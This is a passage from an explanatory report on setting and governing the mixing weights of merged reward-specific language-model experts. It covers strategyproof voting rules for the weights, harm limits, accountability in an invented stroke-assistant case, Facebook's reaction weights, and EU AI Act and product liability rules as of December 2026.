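They also find that ordinary training on everybody's pooled ratings behaves, on average, like a random dictatorship of the raters. It becomes strategyproof if every rater's choices are perfectly consistent. This is compatible with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied methods that estimate each person's preferences separately and then maximise a welfare objective, which leaves room to exaggerate. A perfectly consistent rater has nothing to exaggerate, because she already picks her favourite every time. The clinicians who choose the blunt answer 73% of the time are less consistent, so they can still exaggerate their preference.

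### Is it safer to combine the rewards before training?

Most of these lies work just as well when the developer combines the rewards first and trains one model. Sun and colleagues proved their theorems for that case and used merging only in their experiments. Waiting until deployment mainly changes how often people can cheat and how little effort it takes.

| Way to manipulate | Rewards combined before training | Experts merged at deployment |
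|---|---|---|
| Lie about preferences or size | Affects the one training run | Affects the experts, and λ at every new search |
| Inflate a reward | Increases its share of the weighted sum | Strengthens the expert or shifts the search |
| Recruit more raters from one group | Can increase that group's weight | Improves its expert, but leaves λ alone |
| Change the balance after release | Requires more training | Requires a new λ |
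| Remove a protective expert or reward | Requires more training | Requires a weight of zero |

Merging has a clear advantage in only one respect, which is that it is harder to manipulate by recruiting raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary training already sets weights through who joins the pool of raters. If clinicians supply 80% of the ratings on every question, pooled training in effect gives them 80% of the weight, and nobody has to announce it. With separate experts and λ fixed at one half each, adding more clinicians' ratings doesn't increase the clinicians' weight, though redrawing the boundaries between groups still might.

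Weights fixed before training may also fail to determine how the model trades off rewards, even when no one is manipulating them. According to *GDPO* (2026), a model trained on a weighted sum often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to earn, regardless of the weights. One remedy is to count the easy reward only after the model has reached a set score on the harder one. In work on synthetic speech, *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found that rewards that vary more have more influence, and that dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives more precise control. A group that understood these effects could exploit them without changing the stated weights, and so could a developer, which chooses how to process the rewards.

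Merging mostly adds new powers for whoever holds the experts. An operator with one finished model needs data, computing power and some expertise to shift the balance between groups, and the result is a different model that an auditor might notice. An operator with the experts can shift the balance by changing λ, then restore the original value before an inspection. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that weights and similar settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them". A developer can take most of that power away from operators by keeping the experts on its own servers and logging every change to λ, but the developer then holds the power itself.

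## Can the affected groups set or limit the weights together?

Patients and clinicians could set λ themselves by treating it as a budget. Each expert gets a share, the shares add up to one, and the people affected vote on the division. Residents face the same problem when they vote on how to divide a town's money between parks and schools, and most of the relevant theory comes from research on such votes.

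Suppose the five members of a panel for the stroke assistant propose weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the patients' expert. The mean is 0.5. The member who wants 0.6 can bring the mean closer to it, to 0.58, by proposing 1.0 instead. The median, or middle proposal, is also 0.5, and it stays there if she proposes 1.0. She could move it only by proposing less than 0.5, which would take it further from 0.6.

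People seem to respond to this incentive. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann in which people mostly made extreme proposals when the mean decided the result, and were often sincere when a rule based on medians did.

### When there are three experts

Suppose the developer adds an expert for carers, and three panel members propose these weights.

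| Member | Patients' expert | Clinicians' expert | Carers' expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The medians add up to 1.1, so they can't serve as mixing weights. Dividing each by 1.1 would fix the total, but Caragiannis and colleagues note that this kind of rescaled median is not strategyproof.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a truthful repair for medians that don't add up to one. They add invented votes, called phantoms, to the real ones. With three voters there are four phantoms, and in one version of the rule they are evenly spaced from zero up to some highest value. The rule takes the median of all seven votes for each expert. The phantoms all start at zero, which makes every median zero, and then rise together until the medians add up to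 one.

| Phantoms | Patients' expert | Clinicians' expert | Carers' expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The panel therefore gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). This can be checked by counting the members who want more weight on each expert than it got. There are two for the patients' expert, two for the clinicians' and one for the carers', which matches the 2:2:1 ratio of the weights.

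It isn't obvious that this is strategyproof, because a false vote could change where the phantoms stop. Suppose A wants more for the carers' expert and proposes (0, 0, 1). If the phantoms stayed where they were, the only change would be that the clinicians' expert fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a loss of 0.2 for A, who wanted 0.5 there. The weights would then add up to only 0.8, so the phantoms rise until the total is 1, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This rise adds 0.1 to the patients' expert, which A wanted at zero, and a total of 0.1 to the other two, which A wanted higher. These changes cancel out, so A is still 0.2 worse off than with an honest vote.

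Freeman and colleagues' general proof has the same two steps. If the phantoms stay fixed, a lie can only move the weights away from what the liar wants. Moving the phantoms can bring the weights back, but by no more than the lie moved them. The proof covers every rule in which the phantoms rise continuously and keep their order, whatever their spacing.

### What the rule assumes about voters

The proof assumes that voters judge a result by adding up how far each weight is from the one they proposed. A voter who wanted (0.5, 0.5, 0) would be equally unhappy with (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), because the differences add up to 0.2 in both cases. The assumption would not hold for a voter who objected to any weight on the carers' expert.

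With only two experts, a much weaker assumption is enough: taking the median gives no one a reason to lie as long as each person has a favourite λ and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. With three experts, Caragiannis and colleagues report that the phantom rules are no longer strategyproof if voters' preferences are only single-peaked in this way. The stronger assumption, that preferences depend on the sum of the differences in weights, fails even in the simplified setting of Rame and colleagues, where rewards depend on the straight-line distance between models.

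Real voters don't seem to fit it well either. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets* (2025) showed people pairs of budgets that differed from their ideal and asked them to choose one from each pair. Neither the sum of differences nor two other standard measures consistently predicted most participants' choices. Allowing for some error in judging distances helped, particularly for the straight-line measure, but left most of the remaining inconsistencies unexplained. The phantom rules may still discourage lying in practice, since a profitable lie could be hard to find, but the theorem can't be taken as a guarantee for three or more groups.

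Panel members should also read sample answers from several blends before voting, because equal mixing weights may not give the groups an equal say.

### Majorities and population shares

The median works well when people propose compromises. But if 60 patients and 40 clinicians vote, and each wants only their own group's expert, the median proposal gives the patients' expert a weight of 1 and the clinicians' expert a weight of 0.

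If the panel is evenly split, one person can determine the weight. With ten members proposing 0, ten proposing 1 and one undecided, the median is whatever the undecided member proposes.

Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if, whenever each voter wants all the weight on a single expert, each expert's weight equals its share of the voters. For two experts, spacing the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1 makes the rule proportional. With three patients and two clinicians, the phantoms are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the median of all eleven votes is 0.6. Under this rule, the undecided member of the 21-person panel could move the weight only between 0.48 and 0.52. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (2024) proves that, under very general assumptions, no other strategyproof rule for two options is proportional.

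A proportional rule protects minorities, but in a dispute like this one it gives each group's expert a weight equal to that group's share of the voters. If a hospital invites 2,000 patients and 100 clinicians to vote, and each wants only their own group's expert, the patients' expert gets a weight of 0.95. With equal numbers of seats for the two groups, that weight is 0.5. The hospital therefore sets λ when it decides how many seats each group gets, before anyone votes.

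Such shares also do not necessarily maximise welfare. In the two-expert example, clinicians' reward is 4 − x² and patients' is 4 − 4(1 − x)², where x is the weight on the patients' expert. With 60% patients, the proportional rule gives x = 0.6 and an average reward per person of 3.47. A higher weight, x = 0.86, gives the maximum average of 3.66, because patients' reward falls faster as the model moves away from their expert. The voting rule does not take this difference into account.

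Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, calculate how much proportional rules can cost by a different measure, the overlap between the final weights and each person's proposal. For m options, the best possible total can be up to

(√m + 1) / 2

times the total under the best proportional rule. That is 1.21 for two experts and 1.37 for three. The worst case for two experts occurs when about 71% of voters want only one of them. Giving that expert all the weight produces an average overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.59 under proportional shares, though the other 29% would get nothing. Cembrano and colleagues also present a strategyproof rule, UtilProp, that always achieves at least as much overlap as any other known rule that is both strategyproof and proportional.

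With more than two experts, the panel also cannot have a rule that is always strategyproof, proportional and Pareto-optimal, according to a proof cited by Cembrano and colleagues. The rule with evenly spaced phantoms, for example, is not always Pareto-optimal. If one member proposes (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another proposes (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both wanted 0.8 for the first expert and would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

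Strategyproof rules can also give weights far from the average proposal. If two members propose 0.5 for the patients' expert and two propose 1, the mean is 0.75 but the proportional rule gives 0.5. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found new strategyproof rules outside the phantom family, but proved that any strategyproof rule has the same limitation if it treats voters alike, treats options alike and never jumps suddenly. Under any such rule with three experts, at least one weight can be a third away from its mean.

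### Voting on outcomes instead of weights

These rules divide λ regardless of what the model does. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from people's preferences about answers. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. They summarise a model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature people get from it, on average, than if a coin toss chose between each pair of possible answers.

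Suppose a model's impact is +0.3 on warmth and −0.1 on bluntness. A patient who weights these features at 1 and 0.5 gets 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A clinician who weights them at 0.2 and 1 gets 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the clinician would be better off with the coin toss. Because each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same few impacts, a planner can search for the best model with standard methods for linear problems.

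Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule in effect offers each person a menu of outcomes determined by the other people's reports. An honest report must get her the outcome she likes best on that menu. In the five-person panel, given the other four proposals, the member who wants 0.6 can move the median anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and an honest vote gets her 0.5, the best available. She can move the mean anywhere from 0.38 to 0.58, but an honest vote gets her only 0.50, so she has a reason to lie.

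Random dictatorship, which answers each request as a randomly chosen participant would want, passes this test. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared it with the model that maximised total welfare on four sets of real choices. Random dictatorship produced 15.7% less welfare on kidney allocation, 26.0% less on chatbot answers, 31.0% less on food donations and 41.8% less on trolley problems. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

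Another option is to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on harm:

maximise Σ wₙUₙ, with Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

where Uₙ is the person's welfare, wₙ their welfare weight and bₙ the lowest welfare allowed. The answer is the same as if the planner had used larger weights wₙ + ηₙ and no limits. The extra weight ηₙ is zero for anyone whose limit makes no difference. In the two-expert example, raising the clinicians' welfare weight to about 0.63 likewise met both groups' minimum rewards. The same method works for groups if each group's average preference replaces the individual's.

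The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, whose preferences the researchers reduced to 15 features. Maximising total welfare, training on pooled ratings and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Limits on harm prevented this, but average welfare fell as the limits tightened. Most of that fall came from protecting a small number of people. A group limit would probably reduce average welfare less, because it allows some members of the group to do badly.

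If the list of features leaves out something patients care about, the limit won't protect them from losing it. The assumption of weighted sums looks less worrying, because when Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed utility to be nonlinear, treating it as linear lost at most 4.0% of welfare. But their proofs that people can't gain by lying don't cover the limits on harm, and a group has a reason to exaggerate how badly a model treats it.

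### Turning a harm limit into a permitted range

Groups could agree on a limit and leave the exact λ to each hospital. Suppose patients and clinicians agree that neither group's reward may fall below 3.2. Clinicians' reward meets this limit when x is at most 0.89, and patients' does when x is at least 0.55. A hospital could therefore choose any x from 0.55 to 0.89.

For a real model, the developer would have to find the range by testing. It would score blends in steps of 0.1 on both groups' rewards and permit 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The even split fails because patients get only 3.00, and 0.9 narrowly fails because clinicians get 3.19. Measurement error could change the result at 0.9, so the groups should decide beforehand how much margin to require. A list of approved blends would be safer than a range, because rewards in a real network might dip between two acceptable values.

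A higher limit leaves hospitals less choice. At 3.5 the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.71, and at 3.56 only the maximin blend is left. The groups should also expect some hospitals to choose the edge of the range. If a hospital favours clinicians, patients will get exactly 3.2, so they should agree only to a limit they would accept as their actual result.

Using one number for both groups assumes that their rewards are on the same scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest limits based on the best each person could get, which avoids comparing rewards between groups. For example, each group could keep at least 70% of what it gains from having its own expert instead of the other group's. The permitted range would then be 0.45 to 0.55. The rewards are the same as before, but this range overlaps the first only at the very edge, so the groups would have to choose the kind of limit as carefully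 as the number.

With three experts, the permitted weights form an area instead of a range, and separate upper and lower bounds for each expert may allow combinations that harm somebody. The developer would have to check the whole combination whenever an operator proposed one, and repeat the tests after updating an expert.

### A jury that changes over time

Panel members leave, and people's preferences change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to add new people without retraining the model. The developer first learns a small set of reward functions that capture how people's preferences vary, then describes each person by a set of weights on those functions. If one function measured warmth and another bluntness, a patient might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When somebody new joins, they compare pairs of answers, and the software estimates only their weights.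 Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

For each request, the model writes several answers. The software ranks them as each juror would and applies a voting rule to pick one. The jurors' weights therefore describe their own priorities and are not mixing weights. But a hospital could have the same simulated jurors rank eleven blends of the group experts. It could repeat the vote every year with new jurors while keeping the same experts.

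Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-written weights on six moral values such as care, equality and authority. The estimated weights ranked pairs of answers correctly 86–91% of the time. Four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but on only one question out of three when the jury mixed centuries. On gender equality, two rules favoured one answer and two favoured another. A jury of patients and clinicians would also be mixed, so its members should agree on a voting rule before they see which answer each rule would pick.

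To keep the jury up to date, Freedman suggests dropping people after a fixed number of rounds, ω. The gap between the jury's values and the population's is then at most the sum of the errors in estimating jurors' weights, the error from sampling a limited number of people, and

(ω − 1)δ / 2

where δ is the most that the population's values can shift in one round. If jurors stay for five rounds, this last part is at most 2δ. If they stay for one, it is zero, but the jury is only a fifth of the size and represents the population less reliably.

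The reward functions never change, which limits what new jurors can express. If stroke survivors began to care about something that none of the functions measures, such as whether an answer mentions help with returning to work, no set of weights could represent it. The developer would have to learn new functions and perhaps train another expert.

### What happened when people set weights?

Nobody seems to have asked patients or any other affected group to vote on the mixing weights of a language model. The closest trials were about other decisions.

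One of the largest was about donated organs in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has been developing scores to determine who is offered an organ first. Weimer lists five goals behind them, including treating the sickest patients first, improving long-term survival and helping people who are hard to match. The OPTN weights the goals and the measures of each one to produce a single priority score.

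In early 2022, OPTN invited the public to compare these considerations two at a time, such as waiting time against efficient placement of organs. This technique, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns people's comparisons into numerical weights. The kidney exercise attracted 431 participants (OPTN, 2022). The pancreas exercise attracted only 390, according to a companion report (OPTN, 2022), although OPTN kept it open for eight weeks and presented it at 21 regional and committee meetings.

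Patients made up only 12% of participants in the pancreas exercise, or about 47 people, while 63% were professionals from transplant hospitals. If OPTN had averaged everyone's weights, the professionals would have dominated the result. It could have averaged the weights within each group first, then given each group equal influence, though 47 volunteers may not be typical of patients. The exercise wasn't binding, and OPTN described it as a way to help its committees decide how to rank the considerations.

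A smaller project, WeBuildAI, let people shape the software that matched food donations with charities. Wojtowicz and colleagues reused its data on 19 participants, each of whom made 45 comparisons between possible recipients. Software used such choices to build a model of each person's priorities, and the models then voted on their behalf. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports that, on past donations, the system sent more food than human staff did to organisations serving poorer areas with limited access to food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations took part, but the people who ate the food were not a separate category, so the recipient organisations had to speak for them.

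Models built this way also go out of date. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a 2023 study based partly on interviews with people who run such projects, describes them as a "snapshot" of participants' values. Even teams that repeatedly went back to participants found it hard to keep the models representative, because both the members and their views kept changing. Freedman's method would make each update easier, but somebody would still have to find new participants and persuade them to answer the questions.

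People have also set weights directly when deciding which projects to fund. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure in which a committee first agrees on a few "impact fields", or kinds of benefit it wants from projects. Members then vote online on the weight of each field and on how much of the budget to reserve for their individual votes. Groups discuss how well each project serves each field and award points, while each member separately distributes points among their own favourites. Afterwards, receipts show how each member's and each field's share of the budget was spent. A stroke panel could similarly fix part of λ by agreement between the groups and leave the rest to individual votes.

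## Who is accountable for the weights?

A stroke patient goes home with a letter that the stroke assistant drafted. She can't follow it, stops taking one of her drugs and has a second stroke. Accountability for the assistant's mixing weights means that she, or somebody acting for her, can find out who chose them, demand the reasons and get a correction. Mark Bovens defines accountability similarly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question and judge it, and the first party may face consequences.

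Accountability is different from blame. A nurse may have to explain a setting even though she had good reason to think it was harmless, and a company may pay compensation without explaining anything.

### One letter, three decisions

In this invented case, the developer supplies both experts, sets a default weight of 0.7 for the patients' expert, and allows weights from 0.2 to 0.8. The hospital lowers the weight to 0.4 because its managers want shorter letters. The ward's software also has a slider labelled "more clinical", which lowers the hospital's setting by up to 0.2. A nurse in a hurry moves the slider all the way, so the letter comes from a blend that gives the patients' expert a weight of 0.2.

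If the patients' reward is 4 − 4(1 − x)², as in the earlier two-expert example, the two changes have these effects.

| Changes to the default | Weight x | Patients' reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 3.64 | – |
| The hospital's only | 0.4 | 2.56 | 1.08 |
| The nurse's only | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.44 | 2.20 |

Suppose patients start to misread letters when their reward falls below 2. The letter would have stayed readable if the nurse hadn't moved the slider, or if the nurse had moved it with the developer's default still in place. The hospital and the nurse can therefore each truthfully say that their own change would have done no harm without the other's. The combined loss is also 0.48 larger than the sum of the two separate losses, and there is no obvious way to divide that extra amount between the hospital and the nurse.

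The developer could have foreseen much of this. It had both reward models and could have scored every blend in its permitted range, including the one at 0.2. It also knew that an operator and a user could each move the weight in the same direction. But it didn't know how many of this hospital's patients have trouble reading, or that the hospital would use the assistant for discharge letters.

The hospital knew both of those things. It may not have had the patients' reward model, in which case it couldn't have measured the loss of 1.08, but it could have asked a few patients to read sample letters. It could also have switched the slider off.

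The nurse knew the patient and could have read the letter before signing it. She probably didn't know that the hospital had already changed the weight, and she couldn't have learned from a label like "more clinical" that she was reducing the patients' share. If she had time to check only one thing, she would have checked the drug doses.

### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

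Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. A person is not excused because others also contributed. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, since that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, which tends to mean that nobody in particular has to answer.

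By that standard, all three parties are accountable, each for something different, and nobody has to divide the 0.48 among them. The nurse is accountable for signing a letter without reading it properly. The hospital is accountable for choosing a weight without finding out how it affected patients, and for leaving the slider on. The developer is accountable for permitting a blend that it either hadn't tested or had tested and found to be poor.

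Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its faults included software errors and the lack of hardware safeguards that earlier models had. Nissenbaum also warned that people tend to blame the computer. A hospital whose software adjusts λ automatically could easily do the same, even though somebody chose the software and the signal it follows.

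### Is a later choice more transparent?

Rame and colleagues count transparency among the benefits of choosing λ after training, and they are partly right. When a developer trains one model on a weighted sum of rewards, nobody can work out the welfare weights from the finished parameters. With a merged model, those weights are a short list of numbers that a hospital can store and publish.

An outsider can even check them. Anyone who has both experts and the deployed model can take a single parameter and calculate

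x = (merged value − clinicians' value) / (patients' value − clinicians' value)

If the values are 0.17, 0.10 and 0.20, x is 0.7. If the hospital used plain averaging, every other parameter on which the experts differ should yield the same x, apart from rounding. An auditor could therefore catch a hospital that published a weight of 0.7 but used 0.4. The check covers only the model in service that day, and it requires access to the experts, which the developer may refuse.

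Changing λ back also restores the earlier model exactly, as long as somebody has kept the experts, but it doesn't withdraw letters already sent.

The main weakness is that λ doesn't show how either group fared. If the developer replaces the patients' expert with one that writes worse letters and the hospital leaves x at 0.6, the patients' reward could fall from 3.36 to 2.80 while a log of the weights showed no change. An average can also hide a problem within a group, since patients who lost some of their language after a stroke might do much worse than the rest.

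### Facebook's points for anger

In one documented case, Facebook staff could easily read and change the weights given to reactions, while the public knew nothing about them. These weights applied to signals in a ranking formula rather than to group experts, and Facebook was both developer and operator.

The *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that in 2017 Facebook weighted each emoji reaction as five likes, and it traces how that weight later changed. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed the link between angry reactions and harmful or low-quality posts.

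In 2020, Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes. That September, it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active on the site. The company had therefore been able to read, question and reverse the weight all along, but it took three years to remove it.

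The public found out because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted versions, which a group of news organisations reviewed. The *Post* published its article in October 2021, four years after Facebook introduced the weight and a year after removing it. The name of the employee who gave the early warning was blacked out. Readers could learn the numbers and the dates, but could not hold any particular person accountable for approving the numbers.

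The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require them to publish the numerical weights, and it wouldn't normally apply to a hospital's letter-writing software.

### What should a record of the weights contain?

A useful record would have to connect each weight to a person and to its results. The hospital's entry in the invented case might look like this.

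| Item | Example entry | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Setter | Head of patient communications, on behalf of the board | Who has to give reasons |
| Date | 3 March, until the next entry | Which letters the setting affected |
| Model versions | Base model, both experts, merging method, digital fingerprint of the merged file | Whether the deployed model is the recorded one |
| Mixing weights | Patients 0.4 (was 0.7), clinicians 0.6 (was 0.3) | What changed and how to undo it |
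| Permitted range | 0.2 to 0.8 for patients, set by the developer | Whether the setter stayed within it |
| Stated objective | Shorter letters that clinicians approve | Whether the aim was acceptable |
| Measured rewards | Patients 2.56 (was 3.64), clinicians 3.84 (was 3.51) | How each group fared |

Organisations are probably most likely to leave the objective vague. Hayes and colleagues give an example from wind farms, where controllers often combine power output and turbine wear in a weighted sum, with weights based on the operators' expertise. Those weights may be good, but nobody else can dispute the reasoning behind them unless the engineers explain it.

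The rewards also need explaining, because a reward model represents only the people who rated answers for it. Kirk and colleagues found that some papers on training models from human feedback report the raters' demographics in full, while others give few details or none. If the ratings behind the patients' expert all came from young volunteers who had never had a stroke, a reward of 2.56 would mean little. The entry should identify the raters and the test prompts, and the hospital should compare the scores with real complaints.

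For the record to help the patient, each letter would need a reference number for the entry in force when the assistant wrote it, and the nurse's use of the slider would have to create a separate entry. That entry would list a weight of 0.2 but no measured rewards, because the hospital never tested that blend. The missing measurements would be a reason to question the hospital, which made an untested setting available, and the developer, which permitted it, before questioning the nurse.

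An operator could still write false entries. The fingerprint makes this harder because an auditor can rebuild the blend from the recorded experts and weights and check that the file matches. The hospital could also rewrite the whole history unless someone outside its control holds a copy of the entries.

### What does EU law require in December 2026?

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention mixing weights. It places most duties on the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. It calls the operator a *deployer*. The most relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

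A stroke assistant could be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It might count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, for example because it helps decide on treatment. Or a hospital might use it to decide which emergency patients to see first, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. An assistant that only gives general information about strokes may well not be high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then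 and the rest were still in development.

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk rules therefore don't yet require a hospital to log λ. A chatbot's provider must already make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to tell them about any weights.

Once the high-risk duties start, a provider will have to document its main design choices, what the system optimises for and the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. Where appropriate, its instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. That would cover part of the record above, at least for the default λ. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years.

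Deployers will have lighter duties, which are set out in the European Commission's *Article 26* and were not changed by the 2026 amendments. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If a patient has a second stroke after eight months, the hospital may already have deleted the log entry for her letter.

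The nurse has no separate duties as a deployer, because she uses the assistant under the hospital's authority. A patient who adjusted the weight at home would have none either, because the law exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

The patient's rights depend on why the system is high-risk. For most listed uses, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Someone put at the back of the queue by a triage system could demand an explanation under the Act, but the patient with the confusing letter probably could not. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected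 breach, though choosing a poor λ isn't in itself a breach.

Under the amended rules, most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new λ counts as a significant design change, and a private clinic with an old system would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

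### When does changing λ make a hospital the provider?

A deployer can become a provider and take on the heavier duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists the ways this can happen, including making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

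| What the hospital does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Picks a λ within a range that the provider assessed in advance | Remains a deployer |
| Picks a λ outside that range, which affects the system's compliance | Becomes the provider |
| Starts using a general information assistant for emergency triage | Becomes the provider |
| Builds its own high-risk assistant from downloaded experts | Is the provider from the start |

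A permitted range could therefore have legal force, even if the developer cannot enforce it technically. It would also make the provider accountable for every value in the range, which gives the provider a reason to keep the range narrow and test it properly.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats systems that keep learning after release separately from other modified systems. Their changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand, so software that adjusts λ by itself would need fixed limits that the provider had tested.

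When the hospital becomes the provider, the developer is no longer the provider of that system. The developer must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the hospital access for testing. That might include the reward models, subject to protection for trade secrets. The 2026 amendments added fines for failing to cooperate. But the developer has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and many developers will presumably add that to their terms.

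Much depends on how regulators interpret these rules. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Why the compute test misses merging

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that others build products on. They have applied since August 2025. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself doesn't settle who has to comply after someone modifies such a model.

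The Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest judging this by whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

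Merging uses almost no compute. A developer that trains an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 7.2 × 10²³ in total. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Averaging two experts takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, which is ten trillion times below the threshold. Even fine-tuning both experts on 100 million tokens each would leave the total about 25,000 times below it.

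The fallback thresholds wouldn't help either. They apply when the modifier can't find out how much compute the original model used. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

An operator who merges experts can reasonably expect to stay outside the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third compute threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, and says that this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". But compute is arguably only an indicator. Setting a protective expert's weight to zero might change a model's behavior dramatically without using any additional compute, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines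 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that regulators will assess significance case by case.

Extending the rules to merging would achieve little unless the duties also changed. For models without systemic risk, a modifier has to document only the additional compute and training data, and a merge uses hardly any extra compute and no new data. The mixing weights matter far more than either. A better test would measure how much the modification changed the model's behaviour, including its reward for each group.

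Information can also get lost between the companies involved. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't require providers of ordinary general-purpose models and the firms that build on them to tell each other about serious incidents. If a hospital whose assistant wasn't high-risk learned that one blend was misleading patients, the Act wouldn't require it to warn the developer, so other hospitals might keep using that blend.

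Supervision is also divided. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group made both the system and its general-purpose model, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. Other companies and public bodies that deploy the system answer to national authorities. The patient might have to complain to one authority about the default and to another about the hospital's change.

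### Compensation, and the American approach

Injured patients can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, but not under the AI Act. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. An injured person needs to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a log of the weights. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that rebuilt its assistant with a λ outside the permitted range might therefore count as the manufacturer.

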